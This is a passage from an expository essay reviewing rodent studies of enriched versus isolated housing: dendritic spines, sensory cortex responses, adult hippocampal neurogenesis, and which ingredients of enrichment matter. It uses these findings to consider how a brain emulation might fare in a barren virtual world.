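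More spines are also not a reliable sign of a healthier brain. Kolb and Gibb note that repeated low doses of amphetamine increase dendritic length and spine density in the medial prefrontal cortex. Learning can come with fewer spines in some regions. Rats trained on a working-memory task had more spines in the medial prefrontal cortex but fewer in the orbital prefrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

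After a month in the empty box, the emulated mouse might have fewer synapses in its visual cortex and longer dendrites in its amygdala than a copy kept in a lively virtual world. A researcher who compared only the total number of connections could miss both differences.

### How much a few stained neurons can show

Tracing neurons is slow, so Golgi studies measure very few cells. Ashokan and colleagues traced six to eight neurons per rat. Their spine counts for the prelimbic cortex came from 12 rats, only four of them enriched, and covered an 80-micrometre stretch of each dendrite. They conclude that prelimbic neurons in enriched rats had over 75% more spines. Multiplying their figures gives roughly twice as many (1.45 × 1.40 ≈ 2.0), but both estimates assume that the rest of the dendrite resembles the stretch they counted.

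The researchers correctly averaged the neurons within each rat before comparing the groups, because eight neurons from one rat are not eight independent tests of its housing. On the first-order branches, the two group averages differed by more than six times the typical spread within a group. With so few animals, a difference this large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

Some samples are even smaller. *MEF2C and HDAC5 regulate Egr1 and Arc genes* reports spine density on apical dendrites, which rise towards the surface of the brain, from three neurons per group. The density was 44% higher in enriched mice (0.95) than in controls (0.66), but one unusual neuron could account for much of that difference.

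The choice of neurons can also affect the result. Experimenters usually leave out neurons whose dendrites were cut off during slicing, and the largest neurons are the most likely to be cut. If neurons from enriched animals are larger, this would tend to exclude more of them and make the effect of housing look smaller than it is. Housing may also affect only some kinds of spine. *Aging and environmental influences on two types of dendritic spines* found no effect of enriched housing on lollipop-shaped spines in the occipital cortex, though their density changed markedly with age.

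The most serious limitation is that the animal must be killed before its brain can be sliced and stained, so each brain provides a single observation. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a slice whether enriched rats gained spines or isolated rats lost them, and they would miss a temporary rise or fall in spine numbers during the experiment.

### Following the same spines in living mice

Researchers follow spines over time in mice whose neurons contain a fluorescent protein. They image a stretch of dendrite in the living brain with a laser microscope, then image the same stretch days later to see which spines have appeared or vanished.

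Spines come and go much faster than one would guess from the stained slices. In the cortex of young adult rodents, only about 20% of new spines last 48 hours and about 3% last up to 30 days, according to *CREB Regulates Experience-Dependent Spine Formation and Enlargement in Mouse Barrel Cortex*. In the hippocampus, *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* found a turnover of about 40% within four days, though in only 14 dendrites from three mice. An emulated mouse with realistic plasticity would therefore lose many connections in any environment. The important questions are whether it gains enough new ones to replace them and which ones it keeps.

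A higher spine count could come from faster formation, slower loss or both. Enrichment seems mainly to speed up formation. *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* summarises imaging experiments in which sensory enrichment or motor training caused a rapid burst of new spines, followed by an increase in both formation and elimination. *Structural dynamics of dendritic spines are influenced by an environmental enrichment* (2014) used imaging to follow spines in the somatosensory cortex of animals in enriched cages, and reported that enrichment led to new ones.

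The same summary reports that trimming a mouse's whiskers at about 30 days of age, which removes much of its sense of touch, mainly reduced the elimination of spines. So poorer input doesn't always reduce the number of connections. These mice were young, however, and brains of that age normally shed many of the spines they produced earlier. The trimmed mice may have kept spines that experience would otherwise have removed. An adult brain has already done most of this pruning, so the result may not carry over to an emulated adult.

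Imaging can also measure the size of spines, which roughly indicates how strong their synapses are. *Environmental enrichment enhances patterning and remodeling of synaptic nanoarchitecture* found that spine heads in the cortex of enriched mice were more uniform in size. Their sizes changed less between imaging sessions, but changes in a spine head were more closely correlated with changes in the protein scaffold inside it. Enrichment seems to affect how synapses change as well as how many there are.

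### Stronger responses in the sensory cortex

A brain could add excitatory and inhibitory synapses in proportion without much changing how its neurons respond. Alwis and Rajan (2013) tested whether housing changes neural activity in *Environmental enrichment causes a global potentiation of neuronal responses across stimulus complexity* by recording from the barrel cortex, which processes touch from a rat's whiskers.

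The researchers randomly assigned littermates, at about seven weeks old, to enriched cages (13 rats) or isolation (13 rats). After 8 to 10 weeks, they anaesthetised each rat, threaded one whisker through a motor-driven lever and recorded how small clusters of neurons fired when the lever moved. Some movements were simple ramps, and others reproduced whisker movements recorded in awake rats, for example as they explored a rough surface or touched a rod.

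Firing was stronger in the enriched rats for every type of movement. With the simple ramps, the increase appeared in every recorded layer, and the timing of the response did not change. About as many clusters responded in each group (84 enriched, 86 isolated), so a larger number of responsive clusters does not explain the stronger firing. Alwis and Rajan think that enrichment shifts the balance between excitation and inhibition, especially in the upper layers.

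Stronger firing doesn't necessarily mean better perception. But other recordings in the review found that, in enriched animals, neurons in the somatosensory cortex responded to smaller areas of the body and neurons in the auditory cortex responded to narrower ranges of pitch. Those changes should make it easier to tell similar touches and sounds apart.

The whisker experiment had no standard colony group, so the difference in responses might have come from isolation weakening them rather than enrichment strengthening them. Domínguez-Oliva, Hernández-Avalos and colleagues (2026) note in *Influence of environmental enrichment on rodents' brains* that many other studies also use isolated animals as controls, which may exaggerate the benefit of enrichment.

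An experimenter could avoid this problem by placing two copies of an emulated mouse in different virtual worlds and comparing each copy's responses with those the original gave at the start of the month. Changes in the strength of existing excitatory and inhibitory connections could make the copies differ even if no synapses were gained or lost, so an emulation with fixed wiring might still respond differently to touch after its time in the empty box.

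## Counting new neurons in the hippocampus

Most of the dendrites and synapses in those experiments belonged to neurons that the animals had kept since early life, but rodents also produce new neurons in the dentate gyrus as adults. In mice, enriched housing leaves more of these new neurons alive a few weeks later, usually without increasing the number of cells born. This is the clearest evidence that housing can change how many neurons a brain has, but it may have little relevance to human emulations, because adult humans may make very few new neurons.

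### How researchers date a neuron

Under a microscope, a mature neuron born last month looks much like one born a year ago, so researchers have to mark new cells as they form. They can inject the animal with bromodeoxyuridine (BrdU), which resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, and if it does so within about two hours of the injection, it builds some BrdU into the copy and keeps it. After the animal dies, antibodies that bind to BrdU reveal the cells that took it up.

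Any dividing cell can take up BrdU, so researchers use other antibodies to find out what the labelled cells became. One binds to NeuN, a protein in mature neurons, and another to S100β, which marks astrocytes. A cell with both BrdU and NeuN is a neuron born around the time of the injection.

To separate birth from survival, researchers count labelled cells at two different times. Kempermann, Kuhn and Gage, in *Experience-Induced Neurogenesis in the Senescent Dentate Gyrus* (1998), gave mice one injection a day for 12 days. They killed some of the mice a day after the last injection and the others four weeks later. The early count mainly reflects how many cells were born, while the later one also depends on how many have died and what the survivors have become:

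new neurons = labelled cells after one day × fraction that survive × fraction that become neurons

If enriched and standard mice have the same number of labelled cells after one day but different numbers of new neurons after four weeks, housing must have affected what happened to the cells after they were born.

Daily BrdU injections miss cells that copy their DNA at other times of day, BrdU may damage some cells, and a labelled cell that divides again passes the label to its daughter cells. These problems affect both groups, so they distort the absolute numbers more than the comparison. But Kempermann and colleagues point out that equal early counts could also come from a smaller group of parent cells dividing faster.

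### The first experiment, in young mice

Gerd Kempermann, Georg Kuhn and Fred Gage, then at the Salk Institute in California, reported in Nature in 1997 that enriched mice had more neurons in the dentate gyrus. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probing the Workings of Hearts and Minds*, the researchers separated closely related mice into the two kinds of housing when they were 21 days old. The mice stayed there for 40 days, took tests and then went back for another 23 days. The enriched cages had running wheels, and the mice in them ate a varied diet.

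At the end, the enriched mice had 57% more surviving labelled cells than their littermates in standard cages, although housing had not changed the number of cells born. They also had 15% more granule cells, the main type of neuron in the dentate gyrus. Gage told the newspaper that an effect one-tenth as large would have surprised his team.

The 15% difference is surprisingly large, even given the 57% increase in new neurons. In *Genetic influence on neurogenesis in the dentate gyrus of adult mice* (Kempermann, Kuhn and Gage, 1997), the same researchers found that C57BL/6 mice, a common laboratory strain, produced new neurons equal to 0.36% of their 239,000 granule cells over six days. That is 0.06% a day, or about 3.8% over the 63 days in the cages. If enrichment raised this by 57%, the enriched mice would end up with about 2% more granule cells.

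Several things could account for the rest. The injections leave many new neurons unlabelled, and the 1997 mice were very young for much of the experiment, an age when neurons form faster. Enrichment may also have kept alive unlabelled cells born before the injections. The 15% figure could therefore be right, but the labelled cells alone do not explain it.

### Middle-aged and old mice

The 1998 experiment used 50 female mice that had lived in standard cages, half of them 6 months old and half 18 months old. For each age, the researchers moved 13 mice to a large enriched cage and kept 12 in standard cages, three to a cage. The surviving mice spent 68 days in these conditions and were about 8 and 20 months old by the end. Female mice of this strain live 26 months on average. The table gives the average counts per dentate gyrus, with labelled cells counted four weeks after the last injection.

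| Cells | 8 months, standard | 8 months, enriched | 20 months, standard | 20 months, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled neurons | 285 | 684 | 32 | 105 |
| Labelled astrocytes | 133 | 185 | 92 | 99 |
| Other labelled cells | 275 | 299 | 154 | 160 |
| All granule cells | 390,000 | 391,000 | 357,000 | 374,000 |

Enrichment more than doubled the number of labelled neurons in the middle-aged mice and tripled it in the old ones. Neurons accounted for about 85% of the extra labelled cells at both ages, and the differences in other cell types were not significant. Kempermann and colleagues think enrichment helps cells survive once they have begun to become neurons. They acknowledge that enrichment might instead cause more uncommitted cells to become neurons, which would give similar counts.

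The early counts showed no significant effect of housing on how many cells were born, but they came from only five mice per group, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

The total number of granule cells hardly differed between housing conditions. At eight months, a 15% gain would have been almost 60,000 cells, and the standard error of the difference between the groups was about 15,000, so the experiment should have detected a gain that large. The extra 15% in the 1997 mice therefore probably depended on their youth. The Salk Institute's *An enriched environment stimulates an increase in the number of nerve cells* (1998) described the result in old mice as an increase in nerve cells. The number of new neurons did increase, but an extra 73 labelled neurons is a very small change among more than 350,000 granule cells.

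Whether new neurons accumulate over a normal life is also uncertain. *Age-related changes in dentate gyrus cell numbers* reports that studies of aged laboratory rodents found no increase in granule cells with age, while the number rose by 30 to 40% in wild bank voles and wood mice. In one study of rhesus monkeys, old animals had 7.8 million granule cells and young ones 5.6 million, but with only 13 monkeys the difference just missed statistical significance.

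### Whether the new neurons improve behaviour

In the 1998 study, both groups of enriched mice found a hidden platform in a pool of water faster than the controls did. They also swam faster, and their routes were not significantly shorter, so they may just have been fitter rather than had better spatial memory.

A better test is to prevent neurogenesis and see whether enrichment still changes behaviour. The Scientist's *No role for neurogenesis in enrichment?* cites two papers with different conclusions. Bruel-Jungerman and colleagues reported in 2005 that new neurons were involved in the better long-term memory that follows enrichment. Meshi and colleagues reported in 2006 that the behavioural effects of enrichment did not require new neurons. Both results can be right if new neurons matter for only some kinds of memory. An emulated mouse that stopped making neurons might therefore keep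 some of the behavioural benefits of enrichment.

### Survival or birth

Most newborn neurons die in any environment. According to *Age-related cognitive decline*, the vast majority die within six to eight weeks. An experiment in *Role of NMDA Receptors in Adult Neurogenesis and Normal Development* shows that enrichment can save some of them. The researchers labelled new cells, waited a week, then put some of the mice in enriched cages for one week. On day 28, these mice had more labelled cells than mice that had stayed in standard cages. The labelled cells already existed when the mice moved, so the enriched cages could not have affected how many were born.

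The evidence on births is less consistent. *Only watching others making their experiences is insufficient to enhance adult neurogenesis* found no increase in dividing cells in enriched mice, but *m6A Modification Involves in Enriched Environment-Induced Neurogenesis and Cognition Enhancement* found an increase after five weeks of enrichment from weaning. Strain also matters. Kempermann, Brandon and Gage (1998), in *Environmental stimulation of 129/SvJ mice causes increased cell proliferation and neurogenesis*, reported more births in a strain that normally makes few new neurons. Differences in running may also explain some of the disagreement, because running can itself increase neurogenesis and laboratories differ in the wheels and running space they provide.

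A longer stay seems to have a larger effect. Mice that Kempermann's group kept in enriched cages from 10 to 20 months of age had five times as much neurogenesis as controls.

All these comparisons are between enriched and ordinary cages, so they give no direct evidence that isolation kills new neurons, let alone old ones. If the emulated mouse could add neurons, the most likely effect of the empty box would be that fewer of them survived than in a richer world.

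### Forty identical mice in one enclosure

Averages like these also hide large differences between animals in the same cage. Kempermann (2019) observes in *Environmental enrichment, new neurons and the neurobiology of individuality* that enrichment researchers have mostly compared groups and largely overlooked individuals.

Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, an annotated edition of a 2013 Science paper by Julia Freund and colleagues, describes an experiment that did follow individual mice. Forty females from one inbred strain, and so almost genetically identical, lived together for three months from about five weeks of age. Their enclosure was 2 metres high and 1.75 metres along each side, with several levels joined by tubes. Each mouse had a small chip in its neck, and 20 antennas around the enclosure recorded where it went.

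Freund and colleagues measured how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure, which they called roaming entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of finding a mouse at antenna *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A mouse that always stayed at one antenna would score 0. One that divided its time equally between two antennas would score 1, no matter how far apart they were or how often it ran between them. A mouse that divided its time equally among all 20 would score about 4.3.

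The researchers divided the three months into four periods and kept a running total of each mouse's roaming entropy. The variance of this total, a measure of how much the mice differed, was 22 times as large at the end as in the first period. Much of this increase comes from summing the scores. If each mouse had repeated its first-period score in every later period, the differences between totals would have been four times as large at the end and the variance 16 times as large, so only the increase beyond 16 times must come from the mice growing more different. More tellingly, a mouse's score in the first period did not significantly predict how fast its total grew afterwards, so the differences at the end were largely new.

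The mice that roamed more widely also tended to have more new neurons. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in neurogenesis (0.46² ≈ 0.21). With 40 mice, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.7. Neurogenesis also correlated significantly with a measure closer to distance travelled (0.35), but not with the total number of antenna contacts, a rough measure of activity (0.13). The experiment is too small to show that range matters more than distance.

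A correlation also can't show that roaming caused the neurogenesis. Mice with more new neurons might be more inclined to explore, or a third factor, such as social rank, might affect both roaming and neurogenesis. Some of the enriched mice had no more new neurons than mice in standard cages.

Two later papers followed up the result. Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exploratory activity and social individuality in genetically identical mice*, describe a second enclosure of 40 mice that ran alongside the first. It should have provided a replication, but the preservation of the brains failed, so the researchers could not count new neurons. Mice that roamed more widely did less social exploring, but this was clear in only one of three observation periods, and the relationship was reversed in the first. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response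 to environmental enrichment* confirmed part of the original result, reporting that enriched female mice had more surviving new cells on average than controls and also varied more in how many they had. The two groups did not differ in the average number of dividing cells or in how much that number varied.

The mice lived in the same enclosure but evidently did not have the same experience. Small initial differences could have led one mouse to explore and another to stay near the nest, so they then encountered different things. Freund and colleagues suggest these initial differences could come from a few leftover genetic differences, chance in gene activity, or chemical changes to DNA that build up as a mouse makes its choices.

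If the model included noise like a real brain's, copies of an emulated mouse could also become different from one another in the same virtual world. An experimenter testing the effects of the empty box would therefore need several copies in each world, since a difference between single copies might have nothing to do with the box. The experimenter should also check whether a copy explores a rich world before assuming that it benefits from one.

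### Whether adult humans make new neurons

After the 1997 result, Greenough and others cautioned in the Los Angeles Times that nobody had evidence of such new neurons in adult humans. Diamond was "very confident" that researchers would find them. A year later, Peter Eriksson, Gage and colleagues reported new neurons in the hippocampus of cancer patients whose doctors had given them BrdU to track tumour growth.

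Healthy people do not get BrdU injections, so later researchers mostly looked for proteins typical of young neurons in tissue removed during surgery or after death. In 2018, two groups did this and reached opposite conclusions. Shawn Sorrells and colleagues found that young neurons in the dentate gyrus declined sharply during the first year of life. They saw only a few at ages 7 and 13, and none in 29 adults. Maura Boldrini and colleagues examined the hippocampus in people aged 14 to 79 who had been healthy before they died, and reported thousands of immature neurons even in the oldest.

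Both groups identified young neurons by staining for proteins, including doublecortin and PSA-NCAM. Doublecortin, one of the main markers, becomes harder to detect if too much time passes before the tissue is preserved, so Sorrells and colleagues could have missed young neurons. Some mature neurons carry PSA-NCAM, so Boldrini and colleagues could have counted cells that were not young.

Ionut Dumitru and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a 2025 paper in Science. They measured which genes were active in individual cell nuclei from people of all ages up to 78, and looked for the dividing cells that produce new neurons. They found these cells in adults, though some adults had many and others hardly any. This makes it hard to argue that adult humans never produce new neurons, but it doesn't establish how many they produce. The study also looked at the birth of new neurons, whereas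 enrichment in mice mainly affects their survival.

The best-known estimate for humans comes from Kirsty Spalding and colleagues in 2013. Nuclear weapons tests raised the level of radioactive carbon in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, and a neuron's DNA keeps a trace of the level at the time it formed. They used this to estimate that each adult hippocampus gains about 700 neurons a day, or 1.75% a year of the subset of neurons that gets replaced. Young C57BL/6 mice add a daily share about 12 times as large, though the difference would be smaller for older mice.

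If a barren virtual world killed every new neuron in a human emulation, Spalding's estimate implies that after a month the emulation would lack about 0.15% of the neurons in the renewing group. If Sorrells and colleagues are closer to the truth, it would lose almost none. The neurogenesis experiments are therefore weak evidence that a human emulation would degrade in a barren world, and the case for that has to rest mainly on changes in dendrites and synapses.

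## Which part of enrichment changes the brain

An enriched cage gives a rat company, space, exercise, changing objects and things to learn at once. Somebody building a virtual world for an emulated mouse could easily add space and scenery but would struggle to make other mice that behave realistically, so it matters which ingredient changes the brain. The Berkeley group and later laboratories tested the ingredients separately. The extra weight of the cortex comes mainly from doing things, whether with objects, in mazes or with other rats, while the extra neurons in the dentate gyrus seem to come mainly from running.

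### Rats that could only watch

Ferchmin, Bennett and Rosenzweig (1973), in *Direct Contact with Enriched Environment Is Required to Alter Cerebral Weights*, kept some rats inside an enriched cage without letting them use it. Each of these "observer" rats lived alone in a mesh cage of 21 by 18 by 16 centimetres, and each enriched cage held three of these mesh cages. Through the mesh, an observer could see, hear and smell the rats outside and sometimes touch noses with them. Four times a day, the experimenters moved each observer to a different enriched cage, where its mesh cage hung from the ceiling or a wall or stood on the floor.

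After 31 days, the enriched rats' cortex was 4.2% heavier than that of their impoverished littermates, who had lived in a separate quiet room. The observers' cortex was significantly lighter than the enriched rats' and only 0.5% heavier than the impoverished rats', which was not a significant difference. With 22 rats in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of about 1%, but watching clearly did not produce most of the effect of living in the cage.

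The observers responded to their surroundings. Just after a move, 48% of them were interacting with another rat, but only 10% still were 15 minutes later. In a test of exploration, they entered fewer compartments than the enriched rats and, if anything, fewer than the rats from the quiet room.

One weakness of the experiment is that the observers' cages had only about 60% of the floor area of the impoverished cages, so the observers lost room to move as well as access to the objects. This probably made little difference to brain weights, since Henderson's mice did not develop heavier brains when given extra bare space.

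The evidence on behaviour is less consistent. Ferchmin and colleagues cite two experiments from 1952 that also used mesh cages inside a larger enclosure. In Hymovitch's experiment, the rats in mesh cages later made almost as few maze errors as the rats that had run free, but in Forgays and Forgays's experiment they did clearly worse. Watching may sometimes teach a rat something useful even if it doesn't make the cortex heavier.

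Pictures had no effect on the cortex either. The Berkeley laboratory showed some rats slides for two hours, twice a day, for 30 days, and their brains weighed the same as those of controls. Another laboratory had reported that rats facing a striped wall differed in brain chemistry from rats facing a blank one, but the Berkeley group could not replicate that result.

Ferchmin and colleagues connect their result with Richard Held's research on active and passive experience. In Held's best-known experiment, published with Alan Hein in 1963, one kitten walked in circles and pulled another that rode in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten learned to guide its paws normally by sight. Held concluded that animals need feedback from their own movements to develop this coordination.

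### Objects and mazes without company

Putting a rat alone in the enriched cage tests whether objects are enough to change the brain. When Rosenzweig and Bennett tried this in 1972, they found only slight effects unless they gave the rat a stimulant and put it in the cage in the dark. They took this to mean that a lone rat needs some encouragement before it will use the objects.

The drug makes this experiment hard to interpret, because repeated doses of amphetamine can add dendritic spines even in rats whose housing stays the same. In a later experiment, Rosenzweig, Bennett and Wu found that stimulants could increase the effects of enriched housing and depressants could reduce them. That fits the idea that the rat's own activity matters, but methamphetamine had no clear effect on brain weights in adult rats.

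Mazes were a better test because they got lone rats to act without drugs. *Maze Training Alters Brain Anatomy and Cortical RNA/DNA* (Bennett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 1977) reports 13 experiments in which a lone rat had to cross the maze box to get between its food and its water. The rats evidently learned the routes, since in a separate group of six, the median time to cross one of the harder mazes fell from 25 seconds to 8 by the fourth trial.

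The table shows how much heavier the whole cortex was in rats from several kinds of housing than in their impoverished littermates. The last column shows the same comparison for the enriched rats in each experiment, because the size of the enrichment effect varied between experiments.

| Housing | Rats per group | Extra cortex weight | Extra weight in enriched rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from a mesh cage | 22 | 0.5% | 4.2% |
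| Alone, with an empty box to cross | 29 | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| Alone, with the same simple maze throughout | 23 | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Alone, with a maze that changed daily | 76 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Twelve together, without objects | 29 | 3.2% | 4.9% |

A changing maze therefore had about 60% of the effect of the full enriched cage. The rats with the empty box had equally large cages and the same daily handling, so neither cage size nor handling explains the difference. They also had to climb to reach their water. In a more strenuous test by Ferchmin and Eterović, rats had to climb the side of a cage and hang upside down while they gnawed their food, but this did not make their cortex heavier.

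In the four experiments that included both mazes, the simple maze added 3.5% to the weight of the cortex, almost as much as the 3.8% added by the changing maze. This is surprising because the simple maze's layout never changed, and a rat could presumably master it within days. The changing maze had a larger effect on the ratio of RNA to DNA in the occipital cortex, however. This ratio roughly indicates how active the cells are, because each cell has a fixed amount of DNA but can make more RNA as it makes more protein.

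Bennett and colleagues conclude that learning causes the changes in the brain. But a rat in a maze also sees more walls, makes more turns and brushes against more surfaces than a rat in an empty box, and the experiments cannot separate these effects from learning. If learning alone caused the changes, a route that stays the same for a month should have much less effect than a new one every day. The results fit better with a broader explanation, that the changes come from a rat having to steer its own movements through a structured place.

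Two hours a day in the different environments changed rats' brains about as much as living in them around the clock. An emulated mouse that spent most of its time in an empty box but had a maze for two hours of each simulated day might likewise change about as much as one that always had the maze. The two hours would have to be simulated time, which could take much more or less than two hours to compute.

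### Company without objects

In 1973 Ferchmin and colleagues thought active contact with varied objects was necessary and sufficient for the effects of enrichment. The group's later results show it is not necessary. In *Social Grouping Cannot Account for Cerebral or Behavioral Effects of Enriched Environments* (Rosenzweig, Bennett and colleagues, 1977), rats living in a group of 12 in a large bare cage showed about half the brain differences of rats that also had objects.

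In the five experiments that tested both company and a changing maze, company alone added 3.2% to the weight of the cortex and the maze alone added 2.9%. The full enriched cage added 4.9%, less than the 6.1% sum of the two. This may be because another rat provides some of the same stimulation as an object, since it also moves, resists and calls for a response. If an emulated mouse could not have companions, a good obstacle course might therefore make up for much of their absence, at least in its effect on the cortex.

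Larger groups complicate the comparison. Rosenzweig and colleagues put 48 rats in three connected cages and found that adding objects made no further difference to the brain. Company might be enough on its own in a group that large, or the cages themselves may have served as a simple maze, since the rats had to climb a wall and run through a tunnel to get from one to the next. The researchers suggested repeating the test in one large open cage.

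An outdoor pen had a larger effect than any of these cages. Twelve rats lived in a pit 9 metres square, with an earth floor, branches, stones and growing weeds. Their cortex became heavier than that of rats in the ordinary enriched cages. The standard enriched cage therefore does not produce the largest effect that surroundings can have, and neither would a virtual copy of it.

A heavier cortex did not always go with better performance. The outdoor rats did no better on one of the group's standard mazes. In another experiment, rats spent 90 days in an enriched cage, in a bare cage with 11 others or in a standard colony cage before solving a series of maze problems. Only the enriched rats made significantly fewer errors than the standard colony rats, although living in a group of 12 is enough to change the brain. Madroñal, López-Aracil and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Enriched Physical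 and Social Environments on Motor Performance, Associative Learning*, found something similar in mice. After a month, mice with objects, whether housed alone or in groups, balanced better on a turning rod and learned faster to work for a reward. All the groups did about equally well on a simpler task, learning to blink at a signal.

The part of enrichment that changes rats' brains most also does not seem to be the part they want most. Ferchmin and colleagues acknowledge that rats approach other rats more than they approach objects, especially if the other rats can respond. If the emulated mouse had the same preference, a maze might protect its cortex but still leave it without the company it most wanted.

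### Isolation as a source of stress

An isolated rat might have a lighter cortex because isolation is stressful, rather than because the rat has nothing to do. Isolation affects more than the brain and body weight. *Enriching the Housing of the Laboratory Rodent* reports that the long bones of isolated rats mature faster than those of enriched rats. Isolated rats also chase their tails and try to escape more than rats housed with others.

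The maze experiments already count against this explanation, since the maze rats were just as isolated as the impoverished ones. The maze may have relieved some of their stress, but Rosenzweig and colleagues cite two other results that are harder to reconcile with it. Adding an obvious source of stress to either kind of housing changed the weight of the rats' adrenal glands, which release stress hormones, but not the weight of their brains. Removing the pituitary gland, which controls the release of those hormones, did not prevent the usual difference between the brains of enriched and impoverished rats.

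These tests make stress an unlikely cause of the difference in cortical weight, but stress could still affect finer measures. Weiss and Bellinger (2006) report in *Social Ecology of Children's Vulnerability to Environmental Pollutants* that stress in pregnant rodents can reduce the birth of new cells in their offspring's dentate gyrus. So isolation stress may well contribute to some differences in neurogenesis or dendrites.

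The experiment on rats without a pituitary suggests that an emulated mouse's cortex would still respond to the empty box even if a modeller left out the adrenal glands and their hormones to protect the animal.

### Running and new neurons

The evidence that exercise causes the changes is much stronger for the hippocampus than for the cortex. *Exercise Influence on Hippocampal Function* describes a 1999 experiment in which Henriette van Praag and colleagues found that a running wheel alone doubled the number of new cells that survived in mice, about as large an effect as that of an enriched cage. According to *Effects of Different Exercise Strategies and Intensities on Memory Performance and Neurogenesis*, neurogenesis also increased with how much the mice ran.

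A running wheel is also an object to climb on and explore, so its effects may not all come from running. *Untangling the Influences of Voluntary Running, Environmental Complexity, Social Housing and Stress* reports experiments that controlled for this by giving some mice a running disc that would not turn. Running was the main cause of the increase in new neurons.

The clearest experiments housed mice with a running wheel, other enriching objects, both or neither. Kobilo and colleagues (2011), in *Running is the neurogenic and neurotrophic stimulus in environmental enrichment*, found that the survival of new cells increased only in mice with wheels. Mustroph and colleagues (2012) reached the same conclusion in *Aerobic exercise is the critical variable in an enriched environment*, and also found that only running improved learning in a water maze.

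Other experiments have had different results. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues describe one by Monteiro and colleagues, and list shelters, cardboard rolls, toys and ribbons in the enriched cages, but no wheel. Among mice housed in groups, those with enrichment had about 600 new neurons per square millimetre and those without it had about 400. Enrichment also increased neurogenesis in mice that lived alone.

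Part of the disagreement may come from treating neurogenesis as one process. *Agrin-Lrp4-Ror2 signaling regulates adult hippocampal neurogenesis in mice* summarises evidence that running makes certain parent cells divide more, while other kinds of enrichment help young neurons survive. An experiment could easily detect one effect and miss the other, depending on when the researchers label and count the cells. Mice in a large cage may also run more, even without a wheel. Running is probably the largest influence on new neurons, but the evidence does not show that it is the only one.

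Even in mice, running does not always increase neurogenesis. *No effect of running and laboratory housing on adult hippocampal neurogenesis* reports that running wheels made no difference to neurogenesis in wild-caught wood mice. In *Aerobic Exercise Promotes Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Ameliorates Cognitive Dysfunction*, running restored the number of new cells in mice with a damaged inner ear but did not significantly raise it in undamaged mice. The undamaged runners still had better working memory, so running may help memory by some route other than new neurons.

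Running and other enrichment also affect different genes. *RNA-Sequencing Reveals Unique Transcriptional Signatures of Running and Running-Independent Environmental Enrichment* compared mice that had a disc they could run on with mice that had a locked disc, tunnels and company. The changes in gene activity did not overlap between the groups. Running mainly affected genes related to synapses and growth, while the other enrichment affected genes related to the material between cells. Treating enrichment as a single quantity that an emulation could have more or less of would therefore be a mistake.

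### Rats and people in virtual worlds

Neuroscientists already put living rats in virtual worlds. In one common arrangement, a harness holds the rat in place on a large ball that turns under its feet, and the scene on the surrounding screens moves as the rat runs. The rat's own steps control what it sees, so it is not passive like the observers in the mesh cages.

Even so, their hippocampus behaves differently in virtual reality. Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus normally fire only when the rat is in a particular place. *Impaired spatial selectivity and intact phase precession in two-dimensional virtual reality* (Aghajan and colleagues, 2015) found that this preference was much weaker in the virtual world, though the fine timing of the neurons' firing stayed largely normal. The preference became stronger when the task led the rats to repeat the same routes. An earlier paper from the same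 laboratory (Ravassard and colleagues, 2013) reported that only 20% of the neurons were active on a virtual track, compared with 45% on a real one.

The most likely explanation is a conflict between the senses. When a harnessed rat turns in the virtual world, the screens show a turn but the rat's inner ear does not register one. *Engagement of neural circuits underlying 2D spatial navigation in a rodent virtual reality system* (Aronov and Tank, 2014) reports that when rats could rotate their bodies in the apparatus, the neurons fired much as they do in real enclosures. An emulated mouse need not have this problem, because it would have no second body whose signals could conflict with those of the virtual one. But a programmer who gave it good vision and no sense of balance could weaken the activity of its hippocampus in a similar way.

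These recordings measure activity while a rat is in the virtual world, not lasting changes in its wiring. Evidence that time in a virtual world can have lasting benefits comes from people playing video games. Clemenson and Stark (2015), in *Virtual Environmental Enrichment through Video Games Improves Hippocampal-Associated Memory*, recruited people who seldom played. For two weeks, one group played Super Mario 3D World, which has detailed places to explore, for half an hour a day. A second group played Angry Birds, which is simpler and two-dimensional, and a third played no game. Only the Super Mario players became better at telling pictures they had seen before from new ones that looked very similar, a task that depends on the hippocampus.

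The players were sitting still, so exercise cannot explain the gain. But the two games differ in scenery, difficulty and how much there is to learn, and the researchers tested memory without observing any neurons. Later work from Stark's laboratory used Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build. Memory also improved in that work, and it improved more in people who explored more widely or built more complex structures. Perhaps people with better memories explored more, rather than the reverse. The same uncertainty applies to the mice whose roaming correlated with neurogenesis.

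Some games may have the opposite effect. West and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of video games on plasticity of the hippocampus*, found that training on first-person shooting games reduced grey matter in the hippocampus of people who navigated by memorised turns, but increased it in people who navigated by landmarks. Training on three-dimensional platform games was followed by growth in the hippocampus or a connected region. So the effect of a virtual world may depend on how its inhabitant navigates, and a world with detailed scenery could still be impoverished for a brain that never has to use it.

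### Designing a world for the emulated mouse

If the emulated mouse responded as the observer rats did, a lively scene outside its empty box would do little for its cortex. The mouse would need to reach the scene and act on it. A few barriers between its virtual food and water might help more than the scene would, and they would take very little computing power.

Exercise is harder to provide. An emulated mouse on a virtual wheel could send commands to its legs and feel the wheel turn, but some of the benefits of running reach the brain through the body. Exercise increases blood volume in the dentate gyrus, and growth factors carried in the blood may contribute to its effects. If the model contained only neurons and a rough virtual body, running would not produce these benefits. A modeller could instead add the effects of running directly, for example by raising the survival rate of new neurons,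 without the mouse having to run.

Copies of an emulation would also allow a much stricter version of the observer experiment. A researcher could let one copy explore a rich world, record everything that reached its senses and play the recording to a second copy. Both would receive identical input, which Held and Hein's kittens did not quite receive, but only the first would control it. If the second copy's connections changed less, or changed in a different way, the difference could not be due to the scenery or the amount of stimulation.

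## Damage or missed growth

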